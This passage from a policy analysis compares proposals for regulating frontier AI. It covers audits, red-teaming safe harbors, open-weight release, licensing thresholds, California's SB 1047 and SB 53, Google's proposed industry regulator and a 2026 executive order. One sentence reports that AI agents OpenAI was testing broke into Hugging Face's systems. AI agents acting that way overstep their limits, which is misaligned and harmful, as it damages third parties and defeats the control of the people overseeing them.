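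Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. This would also make an auditor's income less dependent on any one developer, but someone independent would still have to choose the auditor. The clearinghouse comes closer to resolving the 2024 complaint that companies pick their own researchers. A drafter could combine the clearinghouse with a mandatory fee for every large developer.

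Better access does not guarantee a good audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The Center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers did. Whether audits should be compulsory is a separate question about regulation. California and dozens of countries want them to be, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

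### Open release or vetted access

In 2024 researchers mostly tested Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama was popular because researchers could download it and work on their own machines, without needing an account that Meta could suspend. Open-source AI advocates can therefore propose releasing the weights as a simpler remedy than a safe harbor. A student with no contacts at the company could then study the model's internals without registering a plan or joining an accredited firm.

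Releasing model weights does less to help outside researchers study products that run on a company's servers. In announcing the letter, Longpre and colleagues stressed proprietary models with millions of users, and researchers cannot learn from Llama how another company's chatbot behaves with those users. The chatbot also includes filters and monitoring that do not come with the weights. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argued that red teaming works better the more closely it resembles real use, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Her argument is sound, though HackerOne sells this kind of testing.

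A researcher who downloads a model may still be bound by its developer's conditions. The licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta could also withdraw a researcher's access rights at its discretion, even to an open model. Releasing a model would serve outside researchers much better if its licence had no such terms.

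Many safety advocates object to general release because the developer cannot undo it. Brundage and colleagues list model theft among the risks auditors should examine, so publishing a dangerous model's weights would defeat part of the audit's purpose. They prefer to give a few trusted people access to the information. Their paper's contributors come from many organisations and do not all endorse every claim, so it is not a statement by the safety movement. Still, its approach suits people who want close scrutiny of frontier models without general release.

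Vetted access favours experts with institutional backing, and their contracts may prevent them from publishing much. Open release lets anyone study a model, but developers are least likely to openly release the models that safety advocates most want examined.

The safe harbor avoids this dispute because it applies to any model the public can already use. EleutherAI lists *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* on its website. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published Longpre's talk about it, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* (2024). These are signs of interest from both sides, but they don't show that either organisation supports a particular bill.

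A bill could still lose either group's support over its details. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors that depend on auditors following established best practice. If a legislature required accreditation instead, it would exclude the volunteers and small groups that open-source advocates want to protect. Longpre and colleagues' legal safe harbor avoids this by depending on conduct, but their technical one calls for a recognised institution. The kind of sponsorship that could admit volunteers to NAIRR would help here too. Safety advocates would want the bill to keep a waiting period before publication and allow longer delays for the most dangerous details.

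A legal safe harbor places very little burden on developers of open-weight models. If people run the model on their own machines, there are no accounts to keep open, and the developer only has to refrain from suing. A small open project would find it much harder to meet a duty to give auditors records and staff interviews. A drafter who wants both provisions should put them in separate sections and limit the audit duty to large developers. Open-source advocates could then support the safe harbor even if they opposed the audits.

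## Regulating large developers without a licence

Open-source AI advocates broadly oppose requiring a licence to train or release a model, while AI safety advocates are divided. Some safety advocates have written licensing bills. Others have campaigned for laws that make large developers publish safety plans and report accidents but let them decide when to release a model.

### The case for a licence

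In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body that would license companies building advanced general-purpose models. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before releasing them and report harmful incidents. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, which published *The Elite Eight*, wrote a model bill that would create a federal agency to sort AI systems by how dangerous they might be and require permits for the most worrying ones. Developers of systems with narrow uses, such as fraud detection, could get a quick exemption.

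The main argument for both proposals is that some harm cannot be undone. Fines and lawsuits come after the damage, so they work best when someone can repair it and the company can pay. Neither would be true if a model helped someone start an epidemic. A licence lets an authority review the test results before deciding whether to allow the release.

This argument for licensing is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. That also makes the dispute hard to settle, since supporters think a licence does the most good when it applies to the decision to publish weights, which is the freedom open-source advocates most want to protect.

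A licence to release a model would still not address dangers that arise before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Preventing such accidents requires rules about training and testing, which need not restrict what anyone publishes. Hugging Face, as an open-source advocate and the victim of the break-in, may have its own reasons to want these rules.

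### The case against

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) accepts that people can misuse open models but says the same is true of closed ones. It argues that public access lets more people find faults, and that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and reduce competition. During the dispute over SB 1047, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said, "We're not against there being AI regulation, just the opposite" (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024).

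Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people build when they do not need permission. A broadcaster in New Zealand makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. "None of them asked permission," writes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer. A licence required only for frontier models would probably not have affected any of these projects, so they are a better argument against a broad licence than against a narrow one.

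Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that a licence keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation only if everyone who could build it complies, and that more people can build it as training gets cheaper. Licensing would also leave society relying on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one of them would affect many products at once. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such as in email systems and on social media.

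Their point about compliance has become stronger since 2023. Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. An American authority could refuse to license a model, and a foreign developer could publish a similar one within the year.

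Supporters of licensing can answer that a delay of a few months is useful because software companies could use the time to find and fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. But this is a better argument for a short delay than for a permanent power to refuse licences. A delay would also help much less with biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

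### Where safety advocates divide

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required a licence, so the safety groups behind the two bills were willing to support regulation without one. This does not show that they reject licensing in principle, since they may have left it out because they thought the legislature would never pass it.

Safety groups disagree openly about how strict the rules should be. In March 2025, a working group appointed by Governor Newsom recommended measures such as third-party audits. Some safety groups backed the proposals, while other industry critics wanted tougher compliance rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025).

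Outright objections to prior permission are harder to find on the safety side. One of the plainer ones, about delay, appears in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI risk write. The post discusses a federal plan to examine new models before release, and welcomes the government's decision to shorten the review from 90 days to 30 because "90 days is more than an entire product cycle." It also treats the supposedly voluntary plan as a licence in disguise and announces "The Prior Restraint Era". This is one writer's criticism of one scheme, so it isn't evidence of any organisation's position.

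Some safety groups would likely refuse to sign a statement against licensing. More would probably sign one that asks for specific duties and leaves out licensing.

### How a licence can favour established firms

Much of the cost of following a rule is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, test reports and staff to deal with the authority whether its model is large or small. If this costs $2 million per model, it is 0.4 per cent of a $500 million project and 40 per cent of a $5 million one. The smaller developer might have to spend much less on computing or abandon the model.

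A threshold changes the result. The table assumes one that exempts every project below $100 million:

| Cost of the project | Share spent on compliance, no threshold | Share with a $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% | 0 |
| $50 million | 4% | 0 |
| $150 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The threshold removes almost all of the unfairness, whether or not the law requires a licence. A law that required no licence but imposed heavy paperwork on every developer would still favour large firms. How much work a law demands and whether developers need permission are separate choices, though people often argue about them as if they were one.

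SB 1047 covered only models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that computing gets cheaper so quickly that a competitor could train a model six months later and escape regulation. A threshold based only on operations would prevent this, but it would gradually cover smaller developers. At the rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier for NAIRR, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million on older chips, so $2 million in compliance costs adds 1.4 per cent. If the cost of computing halved five times, the same run would cost $4.3 million and compliance would add 46 per cent.

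SB 53 partly avoids this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a well-funded lab with little revenue could stay below that figure. A better test might count either revenue or spending on AI research, and require an agency to update the training compute threshold every year or two.

A licence makes firms wait for approval, and a threshold spares only the firms below it. If a start-up spends $1 million a month on staff and has no other product, a three-month review would cost it $3 million, more than all the paperwork in the example. An established firm can keep selling last year's model in the meantime.

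*Influence over standards* helps established firms less visibly. They have the most experience of testing frontier models, so officials ask them what good practice is. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 would turn the voluntary commitments of companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create "a level playing field". This is a reasonable way to stop companies from abandoning their promises, but it also means that the firms that made them have already paid for much of what the law requires, while a newcomer has to start from nothing. The effect would be stronger under a licence, because a newcomer that failed to meet the standard could not enter the market.

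Developers who release weights cannot meet some licence conditions, such as monitoring every user or shutting down every copy. A licence with such conditions bans open release even if it doesn't say so. Careful wording can usually prevent this. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models. The version of SB 53 that went before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 only required them to disclose whether they could, and only for models "under their control", so a developer of open weights could comply by answering truthfully.

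### Four questions for any alternative

A drafter can compare rules by asking whether a developer needs prior permission, how much discretion the authority has, who pays, and whether someone who publishes model weights can comply.

| Rule | Prior permission? | Authority's discretion | Who pays | Can an open-weight developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Yes | High | Developer, often through fees | Only if no condition requires control after release |
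| Published safety plan | No | Low if the developer writes the plan | Developer | Yes |
| Incident reports | No | Low | Developer; the state pays to read them | Yes, for incidents it knows about |
| Audits | Only if release depends on passing | Depends on who sets the standard | Developer, a common fund or the state | Yes, for training and testing |
| Liability | No | None for an agency; courts decide | Whoever is found at fault, or an insurer | Poorly, if it must answer for others' changes |

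Requiring developers to publish plans burdens them the least and gives the public the least assurance. SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans (California State Assembly, 2025). Officials therefore have little room to favour one company over another, but a company can write a plan so vague that it is hard to break.

Incident reports give officials evidence for writing better rules later. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse, but an open-weight developer may learn of an incident only from the news, or not at all. The duty to report should therefore begin when the developer learns of the incident. Otherwise, a developer could break the law without knowing that anything had happened.

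Audits come closest to a licence. An audit supplies information when the auditor publishes its findings and the developer may release the model whatever they are. But if a failed audit blocks the release, the auditor is in effect the licensing authority, even if it is a private firm.

Governments can make developers liable for harm without requiring a licence or creating a new agency. But open-source advocates oppose liability more strongly than requirements to publish plans if it makes developers pay for what strangers do. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *California Reframes AI Regulations* called it counterproductive to make developers liable when others use their models to cause significant damage. A narrower rule could hold developers responsible for their own carelessness before release, such as ignoring a test result, and hold others responsible for changes they make later. A small non-profit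 still could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so liability would not resolve safety advocates' concern about irreversible harm.

### SB 53

SB 53 does well on all four questions from an open-source point of view. A developer needs no one's approval, writes its own safety framework, pays for its own compliance and can publish its weights. Large developers must explain how they take account of national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular one. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature. This duty covers some dangers that a licence for release would miss, without burdening open release.

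SB 53's weakness is that it has "no systematic way to verify compliance", as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Earlier drafts would have required independent audits, but the legislature removed this requirement during negotiations over the bill.

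*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, defends this kind of law as a way to learn before regulating further. Companies disclose what they know, and officials use it to decide what to require next. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The approach makes sense as long as further regulation comes in time, and the report says California needs to strengthen its system for assessing models.

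After the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Two explanations fit this industry support equally well. OpenAI may have learned from the accident, or it may now prefer rules that it can afford more easily than its smaller competitors can.

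### Google's industry-funded overseer

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Once a company had built a frontier model, it would join FARO, help fund it and obey its rules. A federal agency would keep a final veto. FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google's examples of similar organisations include FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

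At first, members would publish safety frameworks and hire auditors each year to check that they followed them. Before releasing a materially new model, a company would attest to the FARO that it had done so. The definition of a frontier model would start at 10^26 operations. Google considers that number a poor measure of risk and wants to replace it with a test of dangerous abilities.

An attestation is not a request for permission, but Google also wants the FARO to "verify" safety practices before models reach the American market, and later to set technical standards that models may have to meet. If verification could end in a refusal, the FARO would in effect issue licences, and its board would include the applicants' competitors.

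Outsiders would also learn very little from the audits. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, companies could correct problems before the final report, and the report would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality keeps trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws hidden, but it also removes the public scrutiny that open-source advocates value most. The FARO could publish a summary of each audit without revealing those secrets or flaws.

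Open-weight developers could probably comply with the initial rules. Google would require companies to protect unreleased weights from theft, so a developer could guard a model until it chose to publish it. The later standards are harder to predict, and the people who write them will decide whether open release remains possible.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, addressed this problem in a version he published on 14 July. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Companies would voluntarily submit models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, they could become compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

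The proposal appealed to people who want different things. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has generally opposed anything that looks like licensing but preferred this idea to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who heads the safety research non-profit LawZero, wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules, along with independent audits. Both can support a voluntary first stage, but they would disagree about making the rules mandatory. None of the endorsements in Kahn's account comes from an open-source advocacy organisation, so the offer of board seats is not evidence that open-source advocates accept the plan.

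Kahn also describes how oversight can fail when an industry pays its overseer. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but did not use it in the first year. A consultancy, SLCG, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but that does not easily explain why FINRA labelled no firms. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* also objects to industry influence, arguing that by separating frontier risks from everyday ones, Google helps decide which harms deserve a special regulator.

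The federal government may adopt some version of this. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) cites a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan modelled on FINRA.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes three steps. A developer first asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government then choose those partners together.

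The order says it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It contains no penalty for a developer that does not take part, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes, though companies may not want to displease the government, which is a large customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing.

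Events soon made the difference less clear. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that is neither an open-source nor an AI safety advocate, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that no company could now treat such a request as optional. Its argument about the pressure on companies is convincing, but that pressure came from export controls, which the order did not create.

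The director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The government finished the detailed framework in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A licence with published conditions and a right of appeal could be fairer to a small developer than a voluntary scheme whose rules the developer can't read.

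The plan reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open-source advocates have reason to welcome this. In its September report, Mozilla notes with relief that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". From a safety advocate's point of view, however, the exemption is backwards, because the government would examine models that a company can withdraw but not open-weight models, which it can't. A limited exemption would be easier to defend. It could cover every open model below a stated level of ability and require notice for the few above it.

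### California's November report

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes stricter rules than SB 53 on nearly every point. The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

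The legislature has yet to turn these recommendations into a bill. Safety groups responded warmly. Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, who says the report takes the challenge seriously and lists its mandatory evaluators and emergency powers. AVERI, which promotes audits, praises the combination of government minimum standards and independent verification, and asks the governor to call a special session. Andrew Freedman of Fathom calls the report a "full-throated endorsement" of independent verification organisations. Fathom has a stake in this because, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it sponsored SB 813, the law on certifying these organisations.

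The reactions published by the governor's office include none from open-source AI advocates. The office was collecting praise, so their absence is weak evidence of what they think. They have reason to worry about at least three details.

If the standards covered every developer and verification cost $2 million, a non-profit that spent $5 million on a model would face the 40 per cent burden in the example. AVERI supports classing any company that invests heavily in AI research as a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. That test would cover rich laboratories and exempt small ones only if the heavier standards applied to large developers alone.

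Charlie Bullock of LawAI notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who pays the verifiers and who selects them, although the CalCompute surcharge implies that developers will pay fees. The clearinghouse and common fund proposed for auditors would also work for verifiers, and small developers could then get free assessments.

Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. Newsweek reports that the state envisions several layers of intervention rather than a single off switch. An open-weight developer could only stop its own servers and take down its download page, so a bill should say that the duty is limited to those steps.

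The recommendations also leave open whether a company must pass verification before it releases a model. If so, California will have created a licence, even if the bill doesn't call it one. One alternative is a notice period. A developer above the threshold would file the verifier's report 30 days before release and could then release the model unless the state obtained a court order to stop it. Safety advocates would get a chance to intervene while a model, including an open-weight one, can still be held back. Open-source advocates would accept a delay for a handful of very large models, but the state, rather than the developer, would have to prove its case.

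## Putting shared and disputed provisions in one bill: SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener has twice put CalCompute and whistleblower protection in the same bill as rules for large developers. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protection for more than four months before Wiener added the developer rules. That period was close to a test of whether open-source AI advocates would join a coalition if they didn't have to accept the rules they dislike. None had registered support by the April hearing.

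### What SB 1047 required

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes what SB 1047 would have done. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against intruders and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to prevent that. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

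Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set the audit standards and updated the definition of a covered model. If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could have been fined up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

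These duties would have been hardest for open-weight developers to meet, because they give up most of their control over a model when they release it. Before release, they would have had to judge whether anyone's later changes could make the model dangerous.

### The letter of 8 August 2024

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made a version of this argument in their letter to Wiener, copied to the governor's office and the chairs of three Assembly committees. They welcomed the bill's support for open science and applauded CalCompute in two sentences, but did not mention whistleblower protection.

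Their main objection was to the "reasonable assurance" requirement. At the time, the bill required developers to identify tests whose results would give reasonable assurance that neither a model nor any model other people derived from it would cause or enable critical harm. No test of the original model can fully establish this, because the derived models do not exist yet. A supporter of the bill could answer that a developer can retrain its own model before release and see which dangerous abilities appear. A law can fairly require that, but it is harder to justify making the developer vouch for the outcome, because others may later use better methods or different data.

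The three organisations also objected to letting a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, decide from 2027 which models the law covered. They expected start-ups and universities to reach the threshold as computing improved, so they wanted the law to require the office to update its criteria regularly, in consultation with the open-source community and others. And they thought the bill defined open-source models too narrowly, because developers often attach some legal or technical limits to the models they publish.

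They asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure" but not for a veto. They also said they were committed to working with Wiener on SB 1047 "and other future legislation", which makes their absence from the SB 53 lists harder to explain.

### Mozilla's appeal and the veto

By the time SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, legislators had replaced the Frontier Model Division with the Board of Frontier Models. In its statement to Newsom, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" but objected that the board could oversee the computing thresholds without being required to update them as AI proved safe. It asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks".

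Mozilla did not mention CalCompute in this statement. It had applauded the planned cluster a few weeks earlier, but the plan evidently did not make up for rules that Mozilla expected to harm open-source developers. Adding a popular provision to other disputed bills will probably not soften their opponents either.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether people used a model in high-risk settings. In the passages that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he did not object to CalCompute or whistleblower protection. But a California governor can veto individual items only if they are appropriations, so Newsom could not sign those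 two parts and reject the rest.

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also differed from Mozilla's reasons for opposing it. A law based on his reasons might cover small, specialised models used in hospitals or banks, many of which are open. Open-source advocates got the veto they wanted in 2024, but his argument for it could justify rules that affect more of their members than SB 1047 would have.

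### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom appointed the working group on frontier models whose draft recommendations divided safety advocates in March 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 because she expected it to harm open-source development. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the group's report, had earlier written with colleagues about the benefits of open models and how to measure the risk they add.

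The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. The report recommended that officials focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This suits open-source developers, because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up adds little danger. Similarly, the final text of SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere.

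Safety advocates also got much of what they wanted. The group called for developers to disclose their safety practices, and for an incident reporting system, stronger whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. To explain why disclosure matters, it cited tobacco companies' concealment of what they knew about smoking and cancer.

The group did not endorse any bill, so both supporters and opponents of SB 53 could cite its report. The bill's sponsors based their support letter on four of the report's recommendations, while the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups used the report to argue that the bill had strayed from it. The bill did depart from the report on one point, since the group had advised against thresholds based on a developer's size and SB 53 came to include one based on revenue. But that threshold exempts small developers from the heavier duties, so open-source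 advocates would have gained little if the bill had followed the group's advice more closely.

SB 53 used only part of the group's reasoning about outside evaluation. The group valued outsiders partly because thousands of people were willing to test models, far more than any company could hire. Wiener's July version required each large developer to hire an auditor. No version gave a safe harbor to researchers who test a model uninvited, although that might have interested open-source advocates more than anything in the bill.

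### How SB 53 changed

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces the 5 March text, which contained only the CalCompute and whistleblower provisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI Whistleblower Measure Approved by California Senate Panel* (2025) called it "a slimmed down version" of the vetoed SB 1047. FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), shows that the Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May.

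On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener added safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports to SB 53. The Assembly's privacy committee then added yearly audits, starting in 2030 to give a market for auditors time to develop. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the version just before the larger rewrite of 5 September no longer included the audits. According to FastDemocracy's dates, that version came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

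The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the 11 September hearing, lists many other concessions in the September rewrite. The rewrite removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers and instead required the Department of Technology to advise the legislature. It also required developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, rather than publish the assessments.

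| | March 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers beyond whistleblower protection | None | Safety plans, transparency reports, incident reports, audits from 2030 | The same in lighter form, without audits |
| Who had to comply | Developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for one model | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in yearly revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
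| Highest fine under the developer rules | None | $10 million | $1 million |
| Registered supporters | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Opposed | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Opposed unless amended | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Open-source AI advocates on either side | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positions come from the committee analyses for the hearings of 8 April, 16 July and 11 September. The totals count Encode once. The July column includes the committee's own amendments, such as the audits and the revenue threshold. Organisations had not yet seen these amendments when they sent their letters.

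The highest fine fell from $10 million in the July version to $1 million in the September version, but the $10 million had applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for a second time. The limit for a first offence was already $1 million. For an unknowing mistake that endangered nobody, the limit was $10,000, and a developer that corrected its first such mistake within 30 days paid nothing. The September version has one limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and no period for corrections. A large developer that publishes a document late could therefore face a higher maximum fine than before, and the trade groups complained about this.

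The Senate's unanimous 37–0 vote on SB 53 was for an earlier version, which had CalCompute and whistleblower protection but no developer rules. The committee's analyses from July and September still show that vote at the top. The final text, which included those rules, passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to FastDemocracy.

### Who registered for each version

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) list for the April hearing is the most useful, because the bill then contained only the shared provisions. Besides the three sponsors, the supporters included safety groups such as Redwood Research, Apart Research and the Center for AI Policy, and a few others such as Oakland Privacy. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance were not listed. The committee received no opposition, even from the trade groups that later attacked the whistleblower section.

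Confirming that no open-source advocate ever backed the narrow bill would also require checking the committee analyses from May and late June, since groups could still support it after April. A supporter from those months would probably appear on the July list too, but names sometimes drop out between hearings. Porn Free Colorado, for example, was listed as a supporter in April but not in July.

By July the supporters included the University of California, a large service workers' union and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute, the state labour federation and several parents' groups joined them in September. In July the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and three other associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee's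 opening summary for the September hearing lists only two outright opponents, but the full list at the end has five.

Lists of supporters and opponents from the same week can disagree. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives positions as of 9 September. It includes the Omidyar Network and the California Democratic Party, which the Assembly committee left out, and omits Anthropic. It also lists all eight critics under "opposition", including those the Assembly committee recorded as opposed unless amended. The four open-source advocates are missing from this list too.

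Lists of supporters and opponents show which side each organisation took, but some of their letters gave reasons based on earlier versions of the bill. In July, the Chamber of Progress attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that Wiener had already replaced with a count of operations. The Senate's September analysis still includes the sponsors' statement that the Attorney General could update the definition of a large developer, although an amendment had removed that power a week earlier.

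Trade associations made the open-source arguments that appear in these documents. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said a developer could not be expected to report incidents involving a system it did not control, and mentioned open-source models. In September, they asked for a statement that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. Mozilla had raised a similar concern about SB 1047. But the same associations wanted the law to cover small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. A researcher who searches the analyses for "open-source" could easily mistake the associations' arguments for those of open-source advocates.

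### Why the open-source advocates are missing

Distrust is an obvious explanation, though it was probably not strong. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047 and some of the same organisations behind it, and a legislator can add almost any related provision to a bill after it has gathered its first supporters. An open-source group that endorsed SB 53 in April would have been on record three months later as supporting a bill with safety plans and audits, so caution would have been sensible. But strong distrust should have produced opposition once the developer rules were added in July, and none of the four registered any. Mozilla had also praised Wiener's willingness to collaborate, even while asking the governor to look for alternatives.

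*Limited staff* could explain the silence later in the year. Eight days passed between the July amendments and the hearing on them, and six between the September rewrite and its hearing. In CalMatters' transcript, the committee's chair explains in September that the bill had returned because it had changed so much on the Assembly floor. But the narrow version was public for more than four months, and a one-page letter of support takes far less work than the detailed criticism that Mozilla and its partners had written the previous August.

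That contrast suggests that SB 53 was a *low priority* for open-source advocates. They fought SB 1047 because it threatened something they care about. The March version of SB 53 offered them a study of a computing cluster, conditional on funding nobody had promised, and protection for employees of companies most of them do not work for. The bill was also passing its committees unanimously, so another letter would have changed nothing.

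Open-source groups may also have stayed silent after July because SB 53 satisfied them. The bill met many of the objections in the August 2024 letter. It required developers to describe their own practices instead of giving assurances about harm, and it required the state to consider the open-source community's views before updating definitions. A group could be content with such a bill and still prefer not to endorse the work of its former opponents. This would explain their silence after July better than their silence in April, when the bill had no rules for developers.

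Low priority seems the best single explanation, though it is still a guess. It applies to the whole period, and a small staff would make a low-priority bill even easier to neglect. It may also be that nobody asked these organisations for their support. Sponsors recruit most of a bill's supporters, and the lists don't show whether a missing organisation refused or was never asked. Correspondence between the sponsors and Mozilla or Hugging Face would be better evidence than further study of the lists.

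Removing the disputed rules was not enough by itself to win open-source advocates' support, but they might still support a narrow bill that offered them more, or one whose sponsors approached them at the start.

### One bill or two

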